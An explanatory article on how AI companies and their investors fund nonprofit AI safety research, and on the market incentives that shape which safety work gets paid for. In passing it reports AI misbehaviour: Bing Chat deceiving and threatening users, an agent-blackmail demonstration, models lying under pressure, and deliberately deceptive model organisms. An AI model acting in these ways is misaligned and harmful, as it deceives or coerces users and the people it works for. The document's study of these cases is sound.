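# Company funding of nonprofit AI safety research and the role of market incentives

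## How company money reaches nonprofit safety research

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), do a good deal of this research. Universities, government institutes and nonprofit organisations also do some. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend what it raises on its stated purpose, but much of the money, computing power and model access that safety nonprofits use comes from AI companies or from wealthy people who have invested in those companies.

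Some of these groups do alignment research, which aims to make models pursue what people want and to understand why training can fail to achieve this. A typical problem is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Other groups test finished models by giving them tasks that would reveal a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer system, or by trying to get around their safeguards. An organisation that tests a company's models from outside, or that reviews the company's safety claims, is called an evaluator. After a system has done something it should not have, incident investigators try to establish what happened and what made it possible.

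The source of funding matters because many of the results are assessments of the funders' own products. If an evaluator finds that a new model could help someone build a weapon, the company may have to delay the release. An evaluator that depends on that company's money therefore has a conflict of interest, although this does not prove that its judgments are wrong. Company support also provides things that a small nonprofit could hardly get elsewhere, especially large amounts of computing power and access to the models.

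### What independence consists of

Independence is easier to judge as three separate decisions: who chooses the question, who decides what the evidence shows, and who controls whether and when the result is published. A funder can control some of these and not others. For example, a company might let researchers publish freely and never interfere with their results, but pay only for studies of how outsiders misuse its models and never for studies of its own release decisions. Each paper may be honest, but the field will still know a lot about misuse and little about release decisions. Or a nonprofit might choose its own question and reach its own conclusion, but under a contract that lets the company keep the report from outside readers.

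The terms of a grant mainly affect which questions the recipient studies. An unrestricted grant can be spent on any part of the recipient's work, including rent and salaries, whereas a restricted grant pays for one agreed project. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in unrestricted support over three years, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of the field's funders by Manifund, a grantmaking platform that is itself one of them. The AI Safety Fund, a joint venture of four AI companies and several philanthropies, is now much more restrictive. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, plans to spend the fund's remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects", according to its *AI Safety Fund* page.

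Some money from the company side is unrestricted, but the clearest example went to groups that do not study AI safety. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 organisations, averaging about $307,000 each. The round was for community services, arts and cultural organisations, and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Even an unrestricted grant runs out, and a group that hopes for another has some reason to keep the donor happy.

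### Which groups are nonprofits

Not all safety groups are nonprofits. FAR.AI, which studies how models fail under attack and runs workshops for the field, is a nonprofit research organisation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, as a nonprofit that supports safety research. Among the grantmakers, Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit and the Astralis Foundation a British one. The Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin is a gGmbH, a nonprofit set up as a German limited company with charitable status.

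OpenAI consists of a nonprofit foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Thinking Machines Lab and Mercor, which both offer support to outside safety researchers, are also companies.

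Funders have also begun to back for-profit safety companies. According to Manifund, Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and makes venture investments of up to $5 million or more. Readers therefore cannot tell from a safety organisation's name whether anyone stands to profit from it.

### Five channels

Money from AI companies, or from people who have invested in them, reaches nonprofit researchers in five ways.

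1. In direct grants and fellowships, a company pays researchers or their institution itself, as Mercor, a firm that supplies AI developers with human experts, promised to do in September 2026 with a $5 million programme.
2. In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one pot that makes grants under one set of rules, and the AI Safety Fund has had over $10 million of this kind, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.
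3. A foundation tied to a company can make the grants, and by mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million for what Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, called AI resilience, with the safety of models as one of four areas.
4. Donors who have put money into AI companies also make grants of their own, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, are together funding about $63 million of grants in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
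5. In-kind support is help other than money, such as free model use, office space or the computing that NVIDIA pledged to British safety and security research in October 2026 and valued at $250 million over five years.

One donor can appear in two channels, as Tallinn does because he also gave to the AI Safety Fund. Access to models is in-kind support with no price, although evaluators such as METR may need it more than cash.

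### Fellowships and credits

A company's role is easiest to see when it supports researchers directly. OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot for researchers from outside the company. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and OpenAI mentors. OpenAI did not specify the stipend amount in its announcement. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and by the end they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

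The broad list of priority areas includes ethics, robustness, "agentic oversight" (keeping watch on AI systems that act on their own) and high-severity misuse. It ends with "among others", so the stated terms leave the choice of question fairly open. But OpenAI picks the fellows and supplies the mentors. Fellows receive API credits, which let them query OpenAI's models over the internet, but no access to internal systems. They therefore cannot study some questions, such as how an unreleased model behaves or what happened during training. The announcement requires fellows to produce an output but sets no rule about who may review or delay its publication.

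Some of the coverage was unfriendly. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two internal safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities on its tax filings. The timing is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams had been dissolved in May and October 2024, and a five-month programme with an outside host takes more than a few hours to arrange. The more serious concern is that outside fellows are a poor substitute for an internal team. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* noted that researchers on such programmes typically have no direct authority over product releases, and that OpenAI did not explain how their findings would enter its product decisions.

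Anthropic has run a similar programme for longer and on published terms. It pays each fellow $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over the four-month placement, each fellow costs roughly $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing, before benefits, desks and mentors' time. Fellows work on empirical projects "aligned with our research priorities", mostly with open models and public tools, and aim to produce a public output. More than 80% of the fellows in an early cohort produced papers. Over 40% of the first cohort later joined Anthropic full-time, so the programme serves to recruit staff as well as to fund outside research.

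Constellation's own Astra fellowship, which no AI company runs, pays $8,400 a month and provides about the same computing budget as Anthropic's. Anthropic's stipend is nearly $16,700 a month, about twice as much. A young researcher with both offers has a strong reason to take the one whose projects follow a company's priorities, even if no one forbids any topic.

Some of the findings have been uncomfortable for the sponsor. One fellow's project showed how AI agents working inside a business might turn to blackmail, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and Anthropic sells such agents. But the programme has also widened beyond safety, so counting its whole budget as safety funding would overstate the amount. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the cohort planned for January 2027: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning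 systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

Credits work differently because the company gives away its own product. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning (further training) existing models. The lab had just released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) sets out questions that such a release raises, including whether safeguards can survive retraining by a stranger and whether a model can learn to defend computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. To study the second question, the lab suggests fine-tuning a model on defensive skills and comparing how much its defence and offence improve.

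These are good questions, and the lab describes its list as deliberately non-exhaustive, but researchers answer such questions by fine-tuning, which is what Tinker is for. A nonprofit cannot use Tinker credits to pay salaries or to study how companies decide to release models. Smaller schemes have the same limitation. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after twelve months and work only on its publicly available models. Mercor's programme is more flexible because it covers research hours and conference costs as well as the time of experts from its own platform. It pays the researcher's institution, which may be a nonprofit, but it excludes start-ups that sell AI training data.

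A fellowship, by contrast, pays a person. It reaches nonprofits indirectly, when one of them hosts the fellows or hires them afterwards.

### The sums

Announced sums are hard to compare because "funding" can mean promises, signed grants or money already paid out, and these amounts can differ widely. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, was finalising its $130 million of resilience grants in June but had still not published a list of recipients on 1 November. By early December it had approved $1 billion of commitments over eight months, across all its causes, and had paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

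| Channel | Programme | Sum | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Mercor's safety programme | $5m | September 2026 | Pledged | Manifund |
| Direct | Anthropic fellows | About $125,000 per fellow in stipend and computing | 2026 | Current terms, own calculation | Anthropic |
| Pooled | AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Since October 2023 | Mostly granted | Manifund |
| Pooled | Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute | Over £27m | November 2026 | Size of fund | Manifund |
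| Joint call | Multi-agent safety, by Google DeepMind and partners | Up to $10m | Closed August 2026 | Pledged, no awards announced by 1 November | Manifund |
| Company foundation | OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130m | June 2026 | Being finalised | Zaremba |
| Company foundation | OpenAI Foundation, all causes | About $41m | 2025 | Granted | EconoTimes |
| Company foundation | OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $1bn | December 2026 | Approved, part paid | IT之家 |
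| Donors | Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | $63m | September 2026 | Recommended | Manifund |
| Donors | Coefficient Giving | $409m | 2025 | Granted | Manifund |
| In-kind | NVIDIA computing | $250m over five years | October 2026 | Pledged | Manifund |
| In-kind | Thinking Machines Lab credits | Up to $50,000 per grant | August 2026 | Offered | Thinking Machines Lab |

The known grants that AI companies make in their own name are small compared with philanthropy. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave about forty times the "over $10 million" that the AI Safety Fund started with. The funders for which Manifund lists a 2025 figure gave roughly $566 million in total that year, none of it from the OpenAI Foundation. The expected 2026 amounts on the same list total about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and an estimated $250 million, or about 13%, from the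 OpenAI Foundation.

Those totals are rough. Coefficient's billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess, nearly twice what it had in hand in June. Some money is counted twice, when Coefficient gives it to BlueDot and again when BlueDot passes it on. The list also leaves out company fellowships and NVIDIA's computing, which would add perhaps $50 million a year if NVIDIA spread it evenly.

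Government money is harder to trace. AI Forge, a programme of two American research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, makes awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work, but only US universities may apply in its current round. The British government's Alignment Project combines public money with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, but no one has published each funder's share. FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the principal supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a policy research centre called CSET, and the AI Safety Fund, none of which is a government. Some of the money comes from companies, but FAR.AI did not say how much.

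Trace, a public database, is useful for looking up a particular grant but much less useful for working out what fraction of the field's money comes from AI companies. *Announcing Trace* reported that at its launch in August 2026 the database held over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion and going back to 2003. The compilers filled gaps with their own estimates and used AI for most of the sorting by cause, which Manifund, the database's publisher, warns may be inaccurate. Trace records $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of it.

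The fraction of funding that counts as company money depends on which donors one includes, so better records would not fully settle it. Counting only gifts from AI companies and their foundations, the fraction was very small in 2025 and is growing quickly. Including donors with a stake in those companies, it could be most of the field's funding. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied $444 million of the $566 million for 2025. Their main backers, Moskovitz and Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic but had already made fortunes at Facebook and Skype.

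## Why companies pay for some safety research and not for other kinds

When an AI company pays for safety research, people who paid nothing, including its competitors, usually benefit too. How much of the benefit the company keeps largely explains which research it funds. Economists developed the basic argument around 1960 for industrial research in general, and it holds even if everyone at the company is careful and honest.

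### Research as a public good

People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, and their use does not leave less of it for others. For example, if a company publishes a way to detect when a model is lying, its rivals can apply the method to their own models without making it less effective for anyone else.

Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, explained in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) why firms underfund basic research. A firm weighs the cost of research against its own expected earnings, so it spends too little when the total benefit to society is larger. Nelson expected firms with many kinds of products to fund more basic research than firms with few, because they are more likely to have a use for a surprising result. By that reasoning, Google, with its search engine, phones and cloud computing, should fund more open-ended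 research than a company that sells only AI models.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why a firm cannot simply sell its findings to everyone who would benefit. A buyer cannot judge a finding without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Using a finding tends to reveal it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists heat. The result helps everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, as well as any inventor it prompts to test related metals, but no workable patent law would let the firm charge them all. Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed.

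Arrow expected firms to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are used only in further research. Secrecy helps a firm keep the benefit of its research, but it stops others from using the results, which they could have done at almost no cost. A company that keeps a new safeguard secret, for example, may earn more from it while its rivals' models stay dangerous. Arrow concluded that the "government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" had to pay for research. He also suggested a larger role for institutes financed by industry, government and philanthropy, as many of today's safety nonprofits are.

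Innovators seem to keep a very small share of the gains from their innovations. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that share at about 2.2% in American nonfarm business since the Second World War. This is an average across all kinds of innovation. Safety research that improves a product could return much more to the company, while research that nobody buys could return less.

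### The captured share

Suppose a company spends x on a piece of research whose total benefit to everyone is B(x), both in millions of dollars. The company receives a fraction a of that benefit, its captured share, so it gains aB(x) − x. It keeps spending until the last dollar brings back one dollar. At that point aB′(x) = 1, where B′(x) is the extra benefit to everyone from one more dollar of research. Society receives the whole benefit, so it should spend until B′(x) = 1.

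If spending x million dollars on safety research produces B(x) = 20√x million dollars of benefit, returns diminish, with the first million producing $20 million of benefit and the hundredth only about $1 million. Society should spend until the marginal benefit, B′(x) = 10/√x, falls to 1, which happens at $100 million. A company that captures 20% of the benefit stops when 2/√x = 1, at $4 million.

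If four such companies each receive a fifth of the benefit no matter who pays, one more dollar of research brings each company 2/√X, where X is their total spending. Once X reaches 4, none of them gains by spending more. They might pay 1 each, or one might pay 4 and the others nothing, but the total stays at 4. If a binding agreement makes them act as one, their joint share is 0.8, and they stop spending when 8/√X = 1, at X = 64.

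| Who decides | Share of benefit counted | Total spending ($m) | Total benefit ($m) | Benefit minus cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| One company | 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Four companies separately | 0.2 each | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Four companies under an agreement | 0.8 | 64 | 160 | 96 |

The agreement achieves nearly everything the optimum would, but each member has an incentive to leave. A member that stays pays 16 and receives 32, a net gain of 16. A member that leaves while the other three keep paying pays nothing and still receives about 27.7. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same incentive in AI safety, where every actor benefits from the others' investment and would rather the others bore the cost. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies coordinate their safety research to avoid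 a race to the bottom. A pooled fund is one way to do so.

If a foundation gives $3 million to research on which a company would have spent $4 million, the company can cut its own spending to $1 million, leaving the total unchanged. The foundation raises the total only if it gives more than $4 million, so its money does more good on topics that companies would not fund. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) similarly warns funders that they may waste money by duplicating what companies will do anyway. With this benefit curve, a company spends $100a² million, where a is the share of the benefit it captures, so halving that share cuts its spending to a quarter. At Nordhaus's 2.2%, it would spend about $48,000.

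### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows B(x) in advance. Nelson (2006) wrote in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* that he and Arrow had both stressed uncertainty in their early work but had not seen how badly neat probabilities describe it. Often the people involved had not even imagined the path the research took. Setting a safety budget is therefore a matter of judgment, and two companies with the same captured share could reasonably choose very different budgets.

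The smooth curve also overstates the value of small projects. If an experiment is worthless unless someone spends $20 million on it, its total benefit by the formula is about $89 million, but one company would receive only about $18 million, less than the cost, and would not pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that such high upfront costs, together with benefits that spill over to others, probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied.

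Some economists doubt that free-riding is as easy as the model implies. The Cato Institute's *End Government Science Funding* argues that only working scientists can use other people's science, so a company has to employ good researchers and give them some freedom. It cites a study of the ten largest Japanese drug companies, which earned 19% a year on their own research and the equivalent of 33% on research by the other nine. This argument is a good explanation of why companies that could copy published safety methods still keep safety teams. But the same figures show a very large spillover, and a company that does enough research to keep up with its field may still do far too little. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reviewed the theoretical objections to public research funding and still found that the evidence supported the usual presumption of underinvestment.

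The model also omits what people at the companies care about. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left such values out of their analysis because it was unclear which topics they would favour, and because profit may matter more as the stakes grow.

Nelson also regretted that his 1959 argument treated universities and public laboratories mainly as a remedy for market failures, although they have distinct practices, such as publishing everything. The same $4 million may produce more total benefit at a nonprofit that publishes its research than at a company that does not.

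### When a finding costs the company money

Safety research can lose a company money by revealing a reason to delay a product or by giving lawmakers a reason to regulate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a danger that delays a launch at a cost of $50 million, and otherwise earns the company $2 million in good publicity. On average the company gains $1.8 million and loses $5 million, so it is $3.2 million worse off before paying for the study. The public might benefit a great deal from the study, but the share of its value that the company captures is negative. The company would rather not have the study even if a charity paid for all of it.

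A company often wants to know about a danger before release, because finding it early may prevent a far more expensive accident later. It has much less interest in telling others. After Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became deceptive and even threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). The patch protected Microsoft's own product, while a report would have helped everyone else building such assistants but done some harm to Microsoft's public image.

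### Which safety work pays

Delaney and colleagues examined company incentives related to reputation, regulation and usefulness. They also sorted by topic 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit from each topic companies capture, but this analysis allows a rough ranking.

Companies capture a large share of the benefit from reliability work. The largest group in the sample, with 31 papers, was about improving the use of human feedback in training. The best-known technique in this group, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful, which is what customers pay for. Companies probably capture a large share of the benefit from filters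 against misuse as well. A company that stops its model from helping with a weapon avoids a scandal about its own product, and a filter built around one company's models and users is of limited use to a rival. Companies have good reason not to publish such work, since attackers could learn from it, so counting papers understates how much of it they do.

Companies capture a smaller share of the benefit from methods that work on anybody's model. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. It accounted for 19 of the 80 papers, more than one would expect from the ranking. A company gets credit for the discoveries it publishes, even when anyone can use the method for free, and that credit may help with recruiting. Interpretability research is also fairly harmless to publish and could help companies comply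 with rules that require explainable decisions. Another 9 papers dealt with safety evaluations, which can help a company decide whether to release a model.

Companies have the least incentive to fund research that could support slowing down. A study showing that no known safeguard will work on the next generation of models would benefit the public, but the company that funded it would have to delay its own product or explain why it was going ahead. The closest work in the sample was probably a single paper on model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved to study them. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact) and safety by design to stay neglected unless outsiders funded them.

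That forecast has been only partly right. The companies had published nothing on multi-agent safety by mid-2024, yet in 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners offered up to $10 million for research on it. Companies now sell agents that may have to deal with other companies' agents, so this research is probably worth more to them than before. Anthropic's fellows programme has also paid for a demonstration of blackmail by AI agents. The share of the research's benefits that companies capture changes as their products do, and a gap that a foundation sets out to fill may have closed two years later.

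### Races between companies

In the model above, a company loses nothing when a rival benefits. But in a race for a large prize, a rival's gain may set the company back a great deal, and it then has reason to spend less even on safety work that would otherwise be profitable.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, when they do not mind who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

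Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, it raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk and five run a risk of 60%.

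In this model, letting two teams with μ and e equal to 1 see each other's capabilities raises the risk from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This result may not apply to other races. Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. It would be rash to conclude from the 2013 model that evaluators should keep their results secret.

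*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that each buy computing power and use an amount P for performance and an amount S for safety. A company's performance p is proportional to P^β, and its chance of winning is its share of the companies' total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to S^α/p^θ. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, which is the extra cost of making a system safe as well as capable. When θ is positive, higher-performing systems are harder to make safe. A disaster destroys the prize and harms every company.

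If a company doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α−θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, the factor is about 0.71, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 14%. Cheaper computing therefore makes a race between identical companies more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α/β. A subsidy large enough to put one company out of its rivals' reach makes the race safe, because that company can be careful without being overtaken. A smaller subsidy can do harm, even when it goes to a company somewhat more careful than the others. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many settings but did not prove them.

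Better safety technology can also lead companies to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, a safety breakthrough lets a company build the same system at less risk or a more capable system at the old risk, and competition pushes it towards the more capable system. Drivers may similarly drive faster when they wear seat belts, although seat belts still save lives overall. Among competing AI companies, the extra risk-taking can cancel the whole benefit of the safety technology.

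How much companies offset a safety breakthrough by taking more risk depends on how cautious they already are. If they already build the most capable systems they can, regardless of danger, they have little room to increase performance, so a breakthrough always reduces the risk. If they have been holding back out of caution, a small breakthrough may just encourage them to build more capable systems, and only a large one is sure to reduce the risk. A breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but this requires such restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

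The newest of these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), compares safety spending with slowing down. In it, three companies progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains by arriving early but takes into account only its own share of the danger its speed creates. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on research spending. Forcing every company to raise the safety share of its computing from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way.

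Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions. If the mechanism is roughly right, evidence about whether to slow down is among the most valuable safety research, and companies have the least reason to fund it.

Some experimental evidence supports the psychology behind the race models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, at three levels of private risk, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. A laboratory game leaves out the boards, regulators and customers who may restrain a real company.

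### The case that safety pays

The race models are pessimistic largely because they assume that safety costs a company something and earns it little. That assumption fails where customers insist on safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. In their model, θ is then very low or even negative, and the safety tax disappears.

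*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary business use. A provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Sometimes the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is penalized or loses reputation. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider decides how much safety training to do, the agencies negotiate their fees, and each agency can then add its own training before competing for customers.

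In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its training benefits every agency and it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. A frontier AI company is in the provider's position, so it faces the same captured-share problem. Legal minimum standards raise safety investment in the model, although very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but leaves out catastrophes.

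Concerns about reputation and liability motivate companies most when people can trace the harm to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of this harm falls on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, for example, the victim may not be a customer of the company, and so cannot punish it by cancelling a subscription. The report also warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals.

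Companies accept some costs voluntarily. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise to adopt safety controls and undergo audits. This suggests they see some value in a good reputation or in preventing stricter rules. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it can lower the risk through better precautions but not by slowing the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence on how well leading developers' voluntary measures work in the long run.

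If premiums rose with the risk, insurance could make a company budget for more of the danger it creates. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that lawmakers might require AI companies to insure through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The companies would then share one another's losses and would in effect be partners in safety research, much like the four companies under an agreement in the example above. The drawback, which Arrow had already identified, is that anyone with insurance has less reason to be careful. Insurers usually respond by making the insured company bear part of the loss, but after a catastrophe even that part could be more than the company owns.

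## Whether competition can direct safety money to the best work

Companies may pay for too little safety research overall, but competition could still direct the available money to the people who would use it best. In the ideal case, donors compare research groups and fund the ones that reduce the most risk per dollar. Successful groups grow, and the rest improve or close. Nobody has to plan the field, and a donor who knows a promising researcher can fund them without persuading a committee.

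Competition guided by a bad measure can do worse than splitting the money evenly without any selection. Suppose, with invented figures, that donors have $10 million for two groups. With x million dollars, group A reduces risk by 3√x units and group B by √x units. If donors keep moving money to whichever group would do more with the next dollar, A ends up with $9 million and B with $1 million, for a total reduction of 10 units. An even split achieves about 8.9. But if donors mistake B for the better group and give it the $9 million, the total is only 6.

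For competition to work well, funders should receive the benefit of the work they pay for, be able to measure it, and find out quickly when they have chosen badly. There should also be many funders, and groups that fail should close. Safety nonprofits compete hard for grants, but their field meets none of these conditions well.

### Paying on other people's behalf

Unlike someone who buys a bad umbrella, a donor who pays for bad safety research usually doesn't notice, because any benefit would have gone to the public. A company that funds the research would get part of the benefit itself, so it may notice if that part is missing.

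Donors can care a great deal about results and still not know what they are. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking said that moving money was not the goal and that the team would keep refusing even good proposals. But applicants know more about their own work than donors do, and they have a reason to describe it in whatever terms donors like. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting work that mainly makes models more capable as safety research. It lists grant applications among the causes, along with public relations and the habit of treating anything by a safety team as safety work.

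### Measuring safety

A donor with a reliable measure of safety could check such claims. The obvious candidates are safety benchmarks, standard tests that researchers run on many models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues examined whether these benchmarks measured anything other than general capability, which companies were already improving for commercial reasons.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them all on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they compared the models' ranking on capabilities with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means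 the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

The results varied widely. In the selection below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
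| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
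| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. A company could raise those scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

The choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration correlates with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

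A high correlation between a property and capability suggests that the property will improve anyway as companies build better models. The property may still be important, but a donor's money would probably do more elsewhere. A low correlation is not enough to show that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models at random would also have one.

Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark that distinguishes honesty from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models often lied under pressure. This suggests that researchers can measure at least some safety properties separately from capability.

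Later audits were less encouraging. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared concept did. When companies release a new model, the only bias result they report is often its accuracy on a test called BBQ, which correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, because a concept like bias may have several distinct parts. Either way, the choice of test can decide who looks best to a donor.

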